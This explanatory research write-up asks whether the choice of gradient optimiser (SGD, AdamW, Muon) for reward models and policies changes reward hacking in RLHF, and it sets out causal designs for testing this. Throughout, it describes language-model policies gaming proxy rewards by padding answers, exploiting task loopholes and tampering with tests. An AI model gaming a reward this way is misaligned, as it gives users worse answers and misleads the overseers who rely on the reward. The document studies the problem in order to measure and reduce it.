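# Testing empirically whether optimiser choice changes reward hacking in RLHF

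## Reward models, policies and the optimisers that train them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people actually want. The true reward is usually too laborious or too vague to compute. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains proxy reward without gaining true reward, or while losing it.

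Each training step for a reward model or a policy computes a gradient, which describes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient optimiser is the rule that turns this gradient into a change in the weights. SGD, AdamW and Muon are three optimisers, and they can produce different weights when training the same model on the same data. Few researchers have directly tested whether the choice of optimiser also affects reward hacking.

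### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes the standard pipeline. Labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each pair in a ranking became one comparison. The labels were noisy, with two labellers agreeing about 73% of the time.

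Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a preference pair from a public dataset. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer and more careful in tone. The label records only which answer the person preferred.

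The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer, which would have predicted the next token, gives way to one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To learn from comparisons it needs a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

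Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95%. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round produces a large gradient, and a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin produces almost none. Only differences in score count, since adding five points to every response leaves the loss where it was.

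Liu and colleagues point out that if the last layer is a weighted sum of features of the text, the problem becomes a logistic regression on the difference in features between the two answers. In the South African pair, the winning answer is both more correct and longer, so putting weight on either feature lowers the loss. If too few other pairs in the data separate correctness from length, which features get the weight depends partly on how training proceeds.

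### Training the policy against the score

In the last stage the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less so. Most systems do not maximise the score alone. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy drifts. The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, so its scores deserve less trust further away, and the penalty charges the policy for going there.

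The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, a response that the reward model overrates by just 0.1 becomes about 150 times more likely, relative to an equally good response with an accurate score. The penalty limits reward hacking but doesn't remove the incentive for it. The formula for the optimal policy contains no learning rate or gradient optimiser, so a policy that reached this optimum exactly would be the same whichever optimiser trained it. Real runs stop long before that (InstructGPT's lasted about 500 batches of responses), and their final weights depend on the path the optimiser took.

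Two RL algorithms dominate this stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic or value function, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each response by its advantage $A$, the amount by which it beats that expectation. PPO also clips its updates. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the probability at the time of sampling, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

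With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, InstructGPT's value, a good response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% on that batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, is typically as large as the policy. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

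$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In GRPO, four responses that score 1, 1, 3 and 3 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty directly from the training objective, while InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward at each token.

Some recent systems leave the penalty out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, so developers have dropped it on tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. The paper adds that omitting the penalty makes reward hacking more likely when the proxy is a reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

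### A policy that pads its answers

The best-known weakness of reward models is a bias toward long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces this bias to the people who label the data, who find complex answers hard to assess and mistake length for thoroughness. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by GRPO against a public reward model for 400 steps, with a weak KL penalty. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts for which a judging model compares each answer with a reference answer, the average response grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, fell from 40.1% to 33.9%.

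Li and colleagues then repeated the training with one change, multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer than its group's average. The responses averaged 859 tokens and the corrected win rate rose to 44.1. So the same reward model could improve the policy, but padding had hindered this in the earlier run.

Two more of their results show how easily such a run could be misread. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which they scored without a length correction, the padded policy got 85.8 and the concise one 85.9, so a measure of true reward that shares the proxy's bias would have missed the hack. When they trained the larger Qwen3-8B in the ordinary way, its AlpacaEval responses more than doubled in length, but its length-corrected win rate also rose, from 50.2 to 53.5. Longer answers are therefore a reason to check for reward hacking, but they establish it only if true reward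 doesn't improve too. All these runs used AdamW, so they don't show whether the choice of gradient optimiser affects reward hacking.

Checking a reward model before training does not reliably prevent reward hacking. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the reward models used to train its reasoning model preferred longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality, and that corrections made before training often failed once the policy began to exploit this preference. MiniMax therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever responses grew longer without any gain in task success.

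### Two meanings of "optimiser"

Researchers say a policy has "over-optimised" a reward model when some procedure has searched too hard for high scores. The procedure may be an RL algorithm such as PPO or GRPO, or it may be best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Best-of-n can still hack a reward, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model scores far too highly.

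The RL algorithm turns rewards into a training objective, the software computes that objective's gradient, and the gradient optimiser uses the gradient to set how far each weight moves. Because the gradient optimiser receives no prompts, responses or scores, any RL algorithm can run with any gradient optimiser. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate choices, comparing SGD with AdamW under both GRPO and PPO. It measures ordinary performance, as accuracy on mathematics and coding problems, but not reward hacking.

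### The update rules

Write $W$ for a matrix of weights, $G$ for its gradient on the current batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its gradient, in proportion:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t$$

A weight whose gradient is a hundred times larger moves a hundred times further. SGD with momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of past ones:

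$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, M_t$$

With a momentum coefficient of $\mu = 0.9$, gradients that keep pointing the same way build up to ten times the size of a single gradient, while gradients that flip sign from batch to batch mostly cancel.

RMSProp has no momentum. It gives every weight its own step size, by keeping a running average of the squared gradient and dividing by the square root:

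$$V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, G_t^2, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{G_t}{\sqrt{V_t} + \epsilon}$$

The squaring and division happen entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight with consistently small gradients now moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients.

AdamW combines the two ideas. It averages the gradient, $M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) G_t$, keeps the same $V_t$ as RMSProp, and updates by

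$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat M_t = \frac{M_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat V_t = \frac{V_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

The hats mark a correction to both averages, which start at zero and so are too small at first. The factor $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW differs from the older Adam by applying weight decay separately from the adaptive division.

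These four rules would work just as well if someone unrolled the matrix into a long list of numbers. Muon needs it to be a matrix. Any matrix $M$ factors as $U \Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition: $U$ and $V$ hold matched pairs of output and input directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each pair, its singular value. Muon averages the gradient into $M_t$, keeps the directions and sets every nonzero strength to 1:

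$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top$$

Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it. In the version that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, set out, it first divides $M$ by its overall size and then applies this polynomial, a Newton-Schulz iteration, a few times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,XX^\top X + 2.0315\,X(X^\top X)^2$$

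As *MeqMuon* (2026) describes, Muon updates only the weight matrices in the hidden layers, while AdamW updates the token embeddings, the output head and all parameters that are single vectors. By the same convention, AdamW would update the scalar head of a reward model, so a "Muon" reward model would be trained by both optimisers. Implementations also rescale Muon's step so that its size roughly matches AdamW's.

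### One gradient, three different steps

The optimisers' differences show in a two-by-two example where the gradient is $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, the matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SGD steps by $-\eta\,\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, which keeps the ratio of ten to one. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) analyses Adam with its running averages switched off. Adam then divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value, leaving only the sign, so the step is $-\eta\,\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$. Muon takes the same step if it sets both singular values exactly to 1. In its approximation, the singular values are 0.995 and 0.0995 after the initial division, and three rounds of the polynomial bring them to 0.72 and 0.71.

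Adam and Muon agree here only because the strong and weak directions happen to line up with individual weights. Rotate the same gradient by 45 degrees and it becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values still 10 and 1. All four entries are positive, so the sign step is a matrix of ones, whose singular values are 2 and 0. The weak direction gets nothing. Muon's step is again $-\eta\,\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$, split equally. Leaving out the learning rate, the step divides between the strong and the weak direction as follows.

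| Gradient | SGD | Adam without averaging | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1) | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 10 : 1 | 2 : 0 | 1 : 1 |

In Bernstein and Newhouse's account, each rule takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size, but the rules measure size differently. SGD uses Euclidean length. The sign step limits the largest change to any single weight, so every weight moves by the maximum amount. The $UV^\top$ step limits how strongly the change can act in any one direction, so it acts at full strength in every direction.

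Real AdamW is less extreme than the sign step because its averages shrink the updates to weights whose gradients keep changing sign. Still, if the strong direction of a reward model's gradient corresponded to length and the weak one to correctness, the three rules would learn the two at different relative speeds from the same data. The arithmetic does not show which split is better, because a weak direction may be a rare but real signal or noise. There is some evidence that the features of trained networks differ by optimiser. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon-pretrained models cope better with corrupted inputs, but this measures robustness, not reward hacking.

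### Where the choice enters RLHF

The gradient optimiser that trains the reward model can influence which errors the proxy reward contains. The optimiser that then trains the policy, usually against a frozen reward model, can influence whether and how fast the policy finds those errors. An experimenter can vary either optimiser while holding the other fixed.

OpenAI trained every InstructGPT model with Adam. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to how well it predicted people's choices, but more than one pass over the comparisons quickly led to overfitting. OpenAI did not report whether these reward model variants differed in how easily a policy could exploit them.

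AdamW remains the usual optimiser for reinforcement learning on language models. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this largely to developers carrying it over from earlier training stages, but some developers now use other optimisers in those stages. *Gram Newton-Schulz* notes that two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5, were trained with Muon. Carrying over the optimiser from earlier stages therefore no longer always means using AdamW.

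PPO also trains a third model, the critic. InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model and then trained alongside the policy with its own learning rate. The critic's predictions set the baseline for every advantage, so changing its gradient optimiser could change the policy's training even if the policy's optimiser stayed the same. Anyone who swaps optimisers under PPO has to decide whether to change the critic's too, a decision that doesn't arise with GRPO because it has no critic.

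## What the experiment has to show

Switching a policy's optimiser from AdamW to Muon changes the direction of each training step, usually its size, and therefore how far the policy has moved by the end of training. An experimenter can let all of these differ or hold one equal, and the result can depend on that choice. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this when measuring ordinary performance in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and measured its success rate late in training. In one matched comparison, AdamW reached 38.4% and Muon, at the higher of two learning rates, reached 65.6%. But Muon's weight changes were about 3.5 times as large. When they rescaled Muon to make its changes slightly smaller than AdamW's, its success rate fell to 25.5%.

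So Muon either beat AdamW by 27 points or lost to it by 13, depending on the question, and both results are correct. Researchers have to choose among the same questions before they start an experiment on reward hacking.

### Three causal questions

A developer who is choosing an optimiser wants the total effect of switching. To estimate it, an experimenter compares two recipes, where a recipe is a gradient optimiser together with its learning rate and all other training settings. Each recipe gets the tuning a practitioner would give it. If $H$ is the share of responses that exploit the proxy at the end of training, the total effect is

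$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{tuned recipe A})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{tuned recipe B})\big]$$

with the average taken over seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. If optimiser A hacks more only because it works best at a higher learning rate, the extra hacking still counts in full, since a developer who adopted A would adopt that learning rate too. The tuning should rely on signals that a practitioner would have, such as proxy reward. An experimenter who picked learning rates by true reward would steer each optimiser to its least hacked setting and might erase the very difference under study.

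How well each optimiser is tuned matters a great deal. In one of Ruan and colleagues' comparisons on a larger model, Muon's average success over the whole run was 0.856, against 0.792 for AdamW at its default learning rate. Tripling that learning rate raised AdamW's average to 0.853.

Another question is whether a difference remains once both policies have gained the same proxy reward or moved the same KL divergence from the starting model. If $t(k)$ is the first training step at which a run's KL reaches $k$, the equal-KL difference is

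$$\Delta(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[H_A(t_A(k))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[H_B(t_B(k))\big]$$

The equal-proxy version compares policies at the same proxy score instead of the same KL. These comparisons help a developer who stops training at a KL budget or a target score instead of after a set number of steps. The equal-proxy comparison is also close to the definition of reward hacking. If two policies start from the same model and gain the same proxy reward, the one that gains less true reward has hacked more.

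The remaining question is whether the two optimisers still differ in hacking when they take steps of equal size. To test this, the experimenter calibrates the learning rates to match update RMS, the root-mean-square size of the change that one training step makes to a weight matrix. A remaining difference would suggest that the direction of the updates affects hacking, which interests people who design optimisers or want to explain why hacking happens. If the difference vanished, a developer could keep AdamW and change its learning rate.

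Step size needs this separate treatment because it can cause over-optimisation without any change of optimiser. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, with an RL method that rewards varied output instead of penalising KL. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three model sizes soon over-optimised the reward, but at $10^{-7}$ the smallest model trained stably and improved on its starting point. If the optimiser had changed too, readers could easily have wrongly attributed the difference to it.

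### Why matching on KL can mislead

An experimenter can choose the optimiser and nearly fix the update RMS, but KL results from training. In Ruan and colleagues' main GRPO comparison, Muon moved the policy farther from its starting model than AdamW did. Under the other two RL algorithms they tried, the movement varied with the algorithm and with Muon's learning rate. Comparing runs at equal KL therefore means selecting them by something the optimiser affects.

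An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the optimiser has no effect on hacking. With either optimiser, half the seeds find an exploit early, and their policies end up hacking on 60% of responses. The other half hack on 20%, so both optimisers average 40%. Finding the exploit also moves a policy farther from its starting model, adding 10 to its final KL. Optimiser A generally moves policies farther than B, so A's runs finish at a KL of 40 with the exploit and 30 without it, while B's finish at 30 and 20.

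To make the comparison fair, an analyst now selects only the runs that finished at 30. A's runs in this group missed the exploit and have a hacking rate of 20%, while B's found it and have a rate of 60%. A seems safer by 40 percentage points, but the selection causes the entire gap.

Statisticians know this problem well from medicine. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* discusses a trial in which aggressive treatment reduces the number of patients whose kidneys fail. Comparing heart attacks only among patients with kidney failure gives a misleading estimate of the treatment's effect, because the treatment has changed who is in that group. Statisticians call this collider bias. Kidney failure depends on both the treatment and unmeasured traits of the patient, so selecting on it creates a link between the two. In the invented example, the unmeasured trait is whether the run found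 the exploit early.

Matching can also hide a real effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that conditioning on a variable related to the outcome can "control-away" part of the treatment's effect. Matching on proxy reward carries this risk wherever hacking is the only way to score highly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the context. Under ordinary training, proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, while true reward, measured without the loophole, never rose much above 0.5 under any method. Two runs compared at a proxy reward of 0.9 would both be hacking heavily, so the comparison would miss the effect of an optimiser that had delayed the hack by hundreds of steps.

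The experimenter can partly fix the selection problem by saving checkpoints and comparing runs at the point where each first reached a given KL, as the formula for $\Delta(k)$ does, instead of sorting finished runs by their final KL. If every run reaches $k$, the experimenter discards none of them. The experiment then makes an ordinary causal comparison between two complete procedures, "train with A until KL reaches $k$" and "train with B until KL reaches $k$". If some of B's runs never reach $k$, the bias returns, so $k$ has to be low enough, or training long enough, to include them all.

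Even then, $\Delta(k)$ is not the optimiser's effect "apart from KL". Peng Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a controlled direct effect as the effect of a treatment when an intermediate variable is fixed at some value. This requires a way to set the variable, but experimenters can't set KL directly. They can stop training early or raise the KL penalty, and these two methods may produce different policies at the same KL.

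In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and trained policies against those proxies. Changing the KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy had at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, as if the penalty only stopped training early. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty. They caution that the gold-score result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

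### Whole curves instead of one matched point

Gao and colleagues also argue against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour and barely raise KL. They compared PPO with best-of-n, where $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL of only about 6. PPO reached a far higher KL for a similar gain. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though PPO began with a wider gap between the scores and later peaked at a higher gold score.

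That comparison was between search procedures, but the same concern applies to gradient optimisers. Muon spreads each update across many directions, and some of them may have nothing to do with the reward. If so, part of its KL comes from changes that raise neither proxy reward nor true reward, and at equal KL a policy trained with Muon would look less hacked simply because it had been optimised less. A plot of true reward against proxy reward would show this.

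A single matching point can also land on the wrong side of a crossing. For PPO, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it gives way to over-optimisation. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that optimiser A gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, while B gives $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.25$. At a KL of 9, A leads by 1.68 to 1.58. At a KL of 49, B leads by 2.19 to 1.55, because A's true reward peaked at a KL of 20 and B's is still rising. Someone who reported only one of these points could recommend either optimiser.

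The choice of training step raises the same difficulty. Deng and colleagues compared ordinary RL against two methods that steer training towards flat regions: gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Their figures for true reward look quite different at different training steps.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
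|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The peaks are close together and the final values are identical, so an experimenter who recorded only those would report little or no effect. After one pass, however, SAM had kept more than twice as much true reward as ordinary RL. The two methods delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The paper is a preliminary workshop study, so the exact effect sizes are tentative.

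An experiment on optimisers should therefore report true reward against training step, KL and proxy reward for every run. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) did part of this for image generators. It trained every method it compared until an aesthetics score approached 6.0, judged the results on other measures of quality, and then repeated the comparison across a range of aesthetics scores. Its own method performed well at scores below 7 but declined somewhat at higher scores.

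### Crossing the two optimisers

Since the reward model's optimiser and the policy's optimiser could each affect hacking, an experiment needs a crossed design to separate their effects. The experimenter trains reward models with optimisers A and B on the same comparisons, then trains policies with A and B against each kind of reward model. All four combinations share the same starting models, prompts and measure of hacking. Under PPO the critic's optimiser should stay fixed as well. Here is an invented set of results, with the hacking rate at the end of training:

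| | Policy trained with A | Policy trained with B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained with A | 40% | 25% |
| Reward model trained with B | 42% | 27% |

Switching the policy's optimiser from A to B lowers hacking by $40 - 25 = 15$ points in the top row and $42 - 27 = 15$ points in the bottom row. Switching the reward model's optimiser from A to B raises hacking by 2 points in each column. The interaction is the difference between the two row effects, $15 - 15 = 0$, so the policy's optimiser has the same effect whichever optimiser trained the reward model.

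The full cross is worth running because the interaction might not be zero. If the bottom row had been 25% and 40%, switching the policy's optimiser from A to B would have lowered hacking by 15 points with one kind of reward model and raised it by 15 with the other. Someone who ran only the top row would have recommended B regardless of the reward model. Ruan and colleagues used a crossed design to test whether Muon's advantage depended on a setting that gives credit for individual actions. In three repeats, turning the setting on raised Muon's lead over AdamW by 3.5, 1.3 and 28.1 percentage points. They call the interaction limited, but its size remains uncertain because one repeat differs so much from the other two.

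Reward models trained with different optimisers may also score on different scales, and this can be mistaken for an effect of the optimiser. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models only after the experiments, reasoning that Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss. This would not hold for a policy trained with SGD, because SGD's steps grow in proportion to the gradient. GRPO avoids the problem by dividing scores by their spread within each group. With other algorithms, the experimenter should put the reward models on a common scale before training any policy.

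Suppose that, in the same invented experiment, policies trained with A finished at a KL of 30 and those trained with B at 18. The experimenter checks the checkpoints where A's policies first reached 18 and finds hacking rates of 28% and 30% in the two rows. B's rates at that KL are still 25% and 27%, so the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 3.

The choice of optimiser still makes a 15-point difference for a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps. But a developer who prefers A could get most of the benefit by stopping at a KL of 18, provided that true reward is good enough at that point. The remaining 3 points might reflect a difference in what the two optimisers learn on the way, or might be noise.

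Claiming that KL caused the other 12 points would require much stronger assumptions. One is that nothing else influences both KL and hacking, but an early discovery of the exploit would influence both. The usual way of splitting an effect also depends on how much a run with A would have hacked had its KL been what the same run would have reached with B, which no experiment can observe. Some statisticians regard this as metaphysics, according to Ding's textbook.

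### What each pattern of results would permit

The comparisons are most informative together. The table covers the policy's optimiser, and "none" means a difference too small to matter, estimated precisely.

| Tuned recipes | Equal KL and equal proxy reward | Equal update RMS | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Difference | Difference | Switching changes hacking in practice, and step size and distance moved do not fully explain it. |
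| Difference | None | Either | One optimiser takes the policy further in the same time. Earlier stopping should bring much of the same benefit. |
| Difference | Difference | None | Step size is the likely explanation. Try another learning rate before another optimiser. |
| None | Difference | Either | The optimisers follow different paths but end equally hacked. There is no safety reason to switch unless training stops at a KL or reward target. |
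| None | None | Difference | The direction of updates can matter, but ordinary tuning cancels it out. |
| None | None | None | Any effect is small for these models, this proxy and this kind of hack. |

A lower hacking rate is an improvement only if true reward does not fall with it. An optimiser that barely trains the policy will produce little hacking, and would look like a success in the top rows of the table. The equal-proxy comparison rules this out, because a policy that has learned little never reaches the target score.

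The main evidence about the reward model's optimiser is the difference in hacking between rows of the crossed design. If hacking differs but the reward models predict held-out preferences equally well, the optimiser has changed errors that the usual accuracy check misses. If accuracy also differs, the simpler explanation is that one optimiser trained a better reward model.

A null result is useful only when it is precise. An estimate of 1 point with a 95% interval from −3 to 4 would rule out anything like the 15 points in the invented example, while an interval from −14 to 16 would not. The test bed must also be able to show a difference. If no run hacks, or if every run hacks completely as in the last column of Deng and colleagues' results, the optimisers will tie for reasons unrelated to how they work. A precise null for one exploit, such as padding answers, would not rule out an effect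 on another, such as tampering with a test.

### What researchers have not tested

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled experiment in RLHF that swaps the gradient optimiser, for either the reward model or the policy, and measures reward hacking. This gap doesn't extend to the wider relationship between optimisers and alignment, which researchers can study without RLHF or through other kinds of failure.

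Existing studies that compare optimisers measure performance. Ruan and colleagues recorded task success, and Mukherjee and colleagues recorded accuracy under SGD and AdamW. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) compares AdamW, SGD and Muon when training a model on its own answers under a teacher's guidance. With the standard method, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.2% under SGD and to 29.5% under Muon. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) reports higher training success with a recipe that includes Muon, but the recipe also changes the reward shaping and other settings, so the gain can't be attributed to the optimiser alone. Success or accuracy can rise whether or not reward hacking changes, so these results don't establish whether the optimiser affects it.

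Studies that do measure hacking tend to hold the optimiser fixed, which is sensible when they are testing something else. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, used one optimiser configuration for all the remedies it compared. The largest set of relevant runs is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which trained small Qwen3 models 325 times on coding problems with loopholes. It varied model size, the order of the problems, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate. From the same starting policy, different recipes reached hacking onset, defined as the first step at which half the responses hack, at very different times. The optimiser is also part of the recipe, so it could plausibly matter too.

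All 325 runs used AdamW. The configuration files name an 8-bit version, but it was incompatible with the rest of the software, which substituted standard AdamW at start-up. Anyone who swaps optimisers should confirm which one each run actually used.

The nearest published tests on the policy side change the gradient the optimiser receives, not the optimiser itself. They include Ackermann and colleagues' work on gradient regularisation and Deng, Huang and colleagues' comparison with SAM. Both studies measured true reward as well as proxy reward, and found that changing how the policy is trained can alter hacking without any change to the proxy.

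## Why the reward model's optimiser could matter

The reward model's gradient optimiser could affect reward hacking if many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well, the optimiser helps determine which of them training produces, and some rely more than others on cues a policy can exploit, such as length or formatting. Experiments on small networks support the idea that the optimiser affects which of several equally good fits training produces. Their results conflict on which optimiser produces the better model, and none of them measured reward hacking.

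### Two fits to the same comparisons

A hypothetical reward model scores each answer as $w_c c + w_\ell \ell$, where $c$ measures correctness and $\ell$ measures length. In every training pair, the preferred answer is 1 unit more correct and 3 units longer, so its lead in score is $w_c + 3w_\ell$. The training loss depends only on this lead. Setting $(w_c, w_\ell)$ to $(2, 0)$, which ignores length, or to $(0, 2/3)$, which ignores correctness, gives the same lead of 2 and therefore the same loss.

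Suppose training starts from zero and stops when the lead reaches 2. The gradient always points along $(1, 3)$, so SGD arrives at $(0.2, 0.6)$. Adam moves both weights equally and arrives at $(0.5, 0.5)$. The two models have the same loss.

The two models differ on a pair that was not in the training data, in which the correct answer is 3 units shorter than the wrong one. Both score the correct answer lower, the SGD model by 1.6 points and the Adam model by 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer therefore has a 17% chance of winning with the SGD model and a 27% chance with the Adam model.

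If the sizes are swapped, so that preferred answers lead by 3 units of correctness and 1 of length, SGD learns weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on length, while Adam still learns 0.5 on each. When length and correctness conflict, the SGD model gives the correct answer an 83% chance and the Adam model gives it 73%. SGD puts more weight on the larger feature, which helps only when that is the feature the model should reward.

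Muon would behave like SGD here. The gradient has one row, so it has only one singular value. Muon sets that value to 1, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. Muon can favour different features from SGD only in layers whose gradients have several singular values.

### When SGD relies on the shortcut

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training method to learn simple or dominant features before others. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that SGD has more of this bias than Adam. Their theory uses points on a plane, with one class in a cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster and so also depends on height.

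They proved that gradient descent on a small two-layer network makes every hidden unit point left or right, which produces a straight boundary. With the sign step, which is Adam without its running averages, some hidden units instead point diagonally, towards the high or the low cluster, and the boundary bends. This happens because the vertical part of the gradient is never zero for these units, and taking its sign gives it as much influence as the horizontal part. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss. In a simulation with 5,000 points and ordinary Adam, the bent boundary improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

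The gap was much larger when a cue turned misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate zeros from ones and twos in the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They added a red 2×2-pixel patch to the corner of every zero and a green one to every one and two, then swapped the colours at test time. The SGD network classified 66.6% of these images correctly, and the Adam network 86%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

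Both networks trained until the loss reached 0.005, so they fit the training data equally well, but they relied on the cue to different degrees. The size of that gap is uncertain because each optimiser was tested at only one learning rate and the results include no spread across seeds. The test also measures only robustness to a misleading cue, since no policy searched for inputs that would fool either network.

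Another of their experiments suggests that the length of training matters. They trained a network on strings of 50 binary inputs, in which a simple feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and a complex one always did. With five seeds and the best learning rate for each optimiser, Adam reached 97.9% test accuracy and SGD 89.6%, at comparable training loss. Networks trained with either optimiser learned the simple feature early, but those trained with Adam later largely stopped using it. Training lasted up to 80,000 passes over the data. Reward models are often trained for only one pass, because more can cause overfitting, so training might end while an Adam-trained model still relies on a simple feature.

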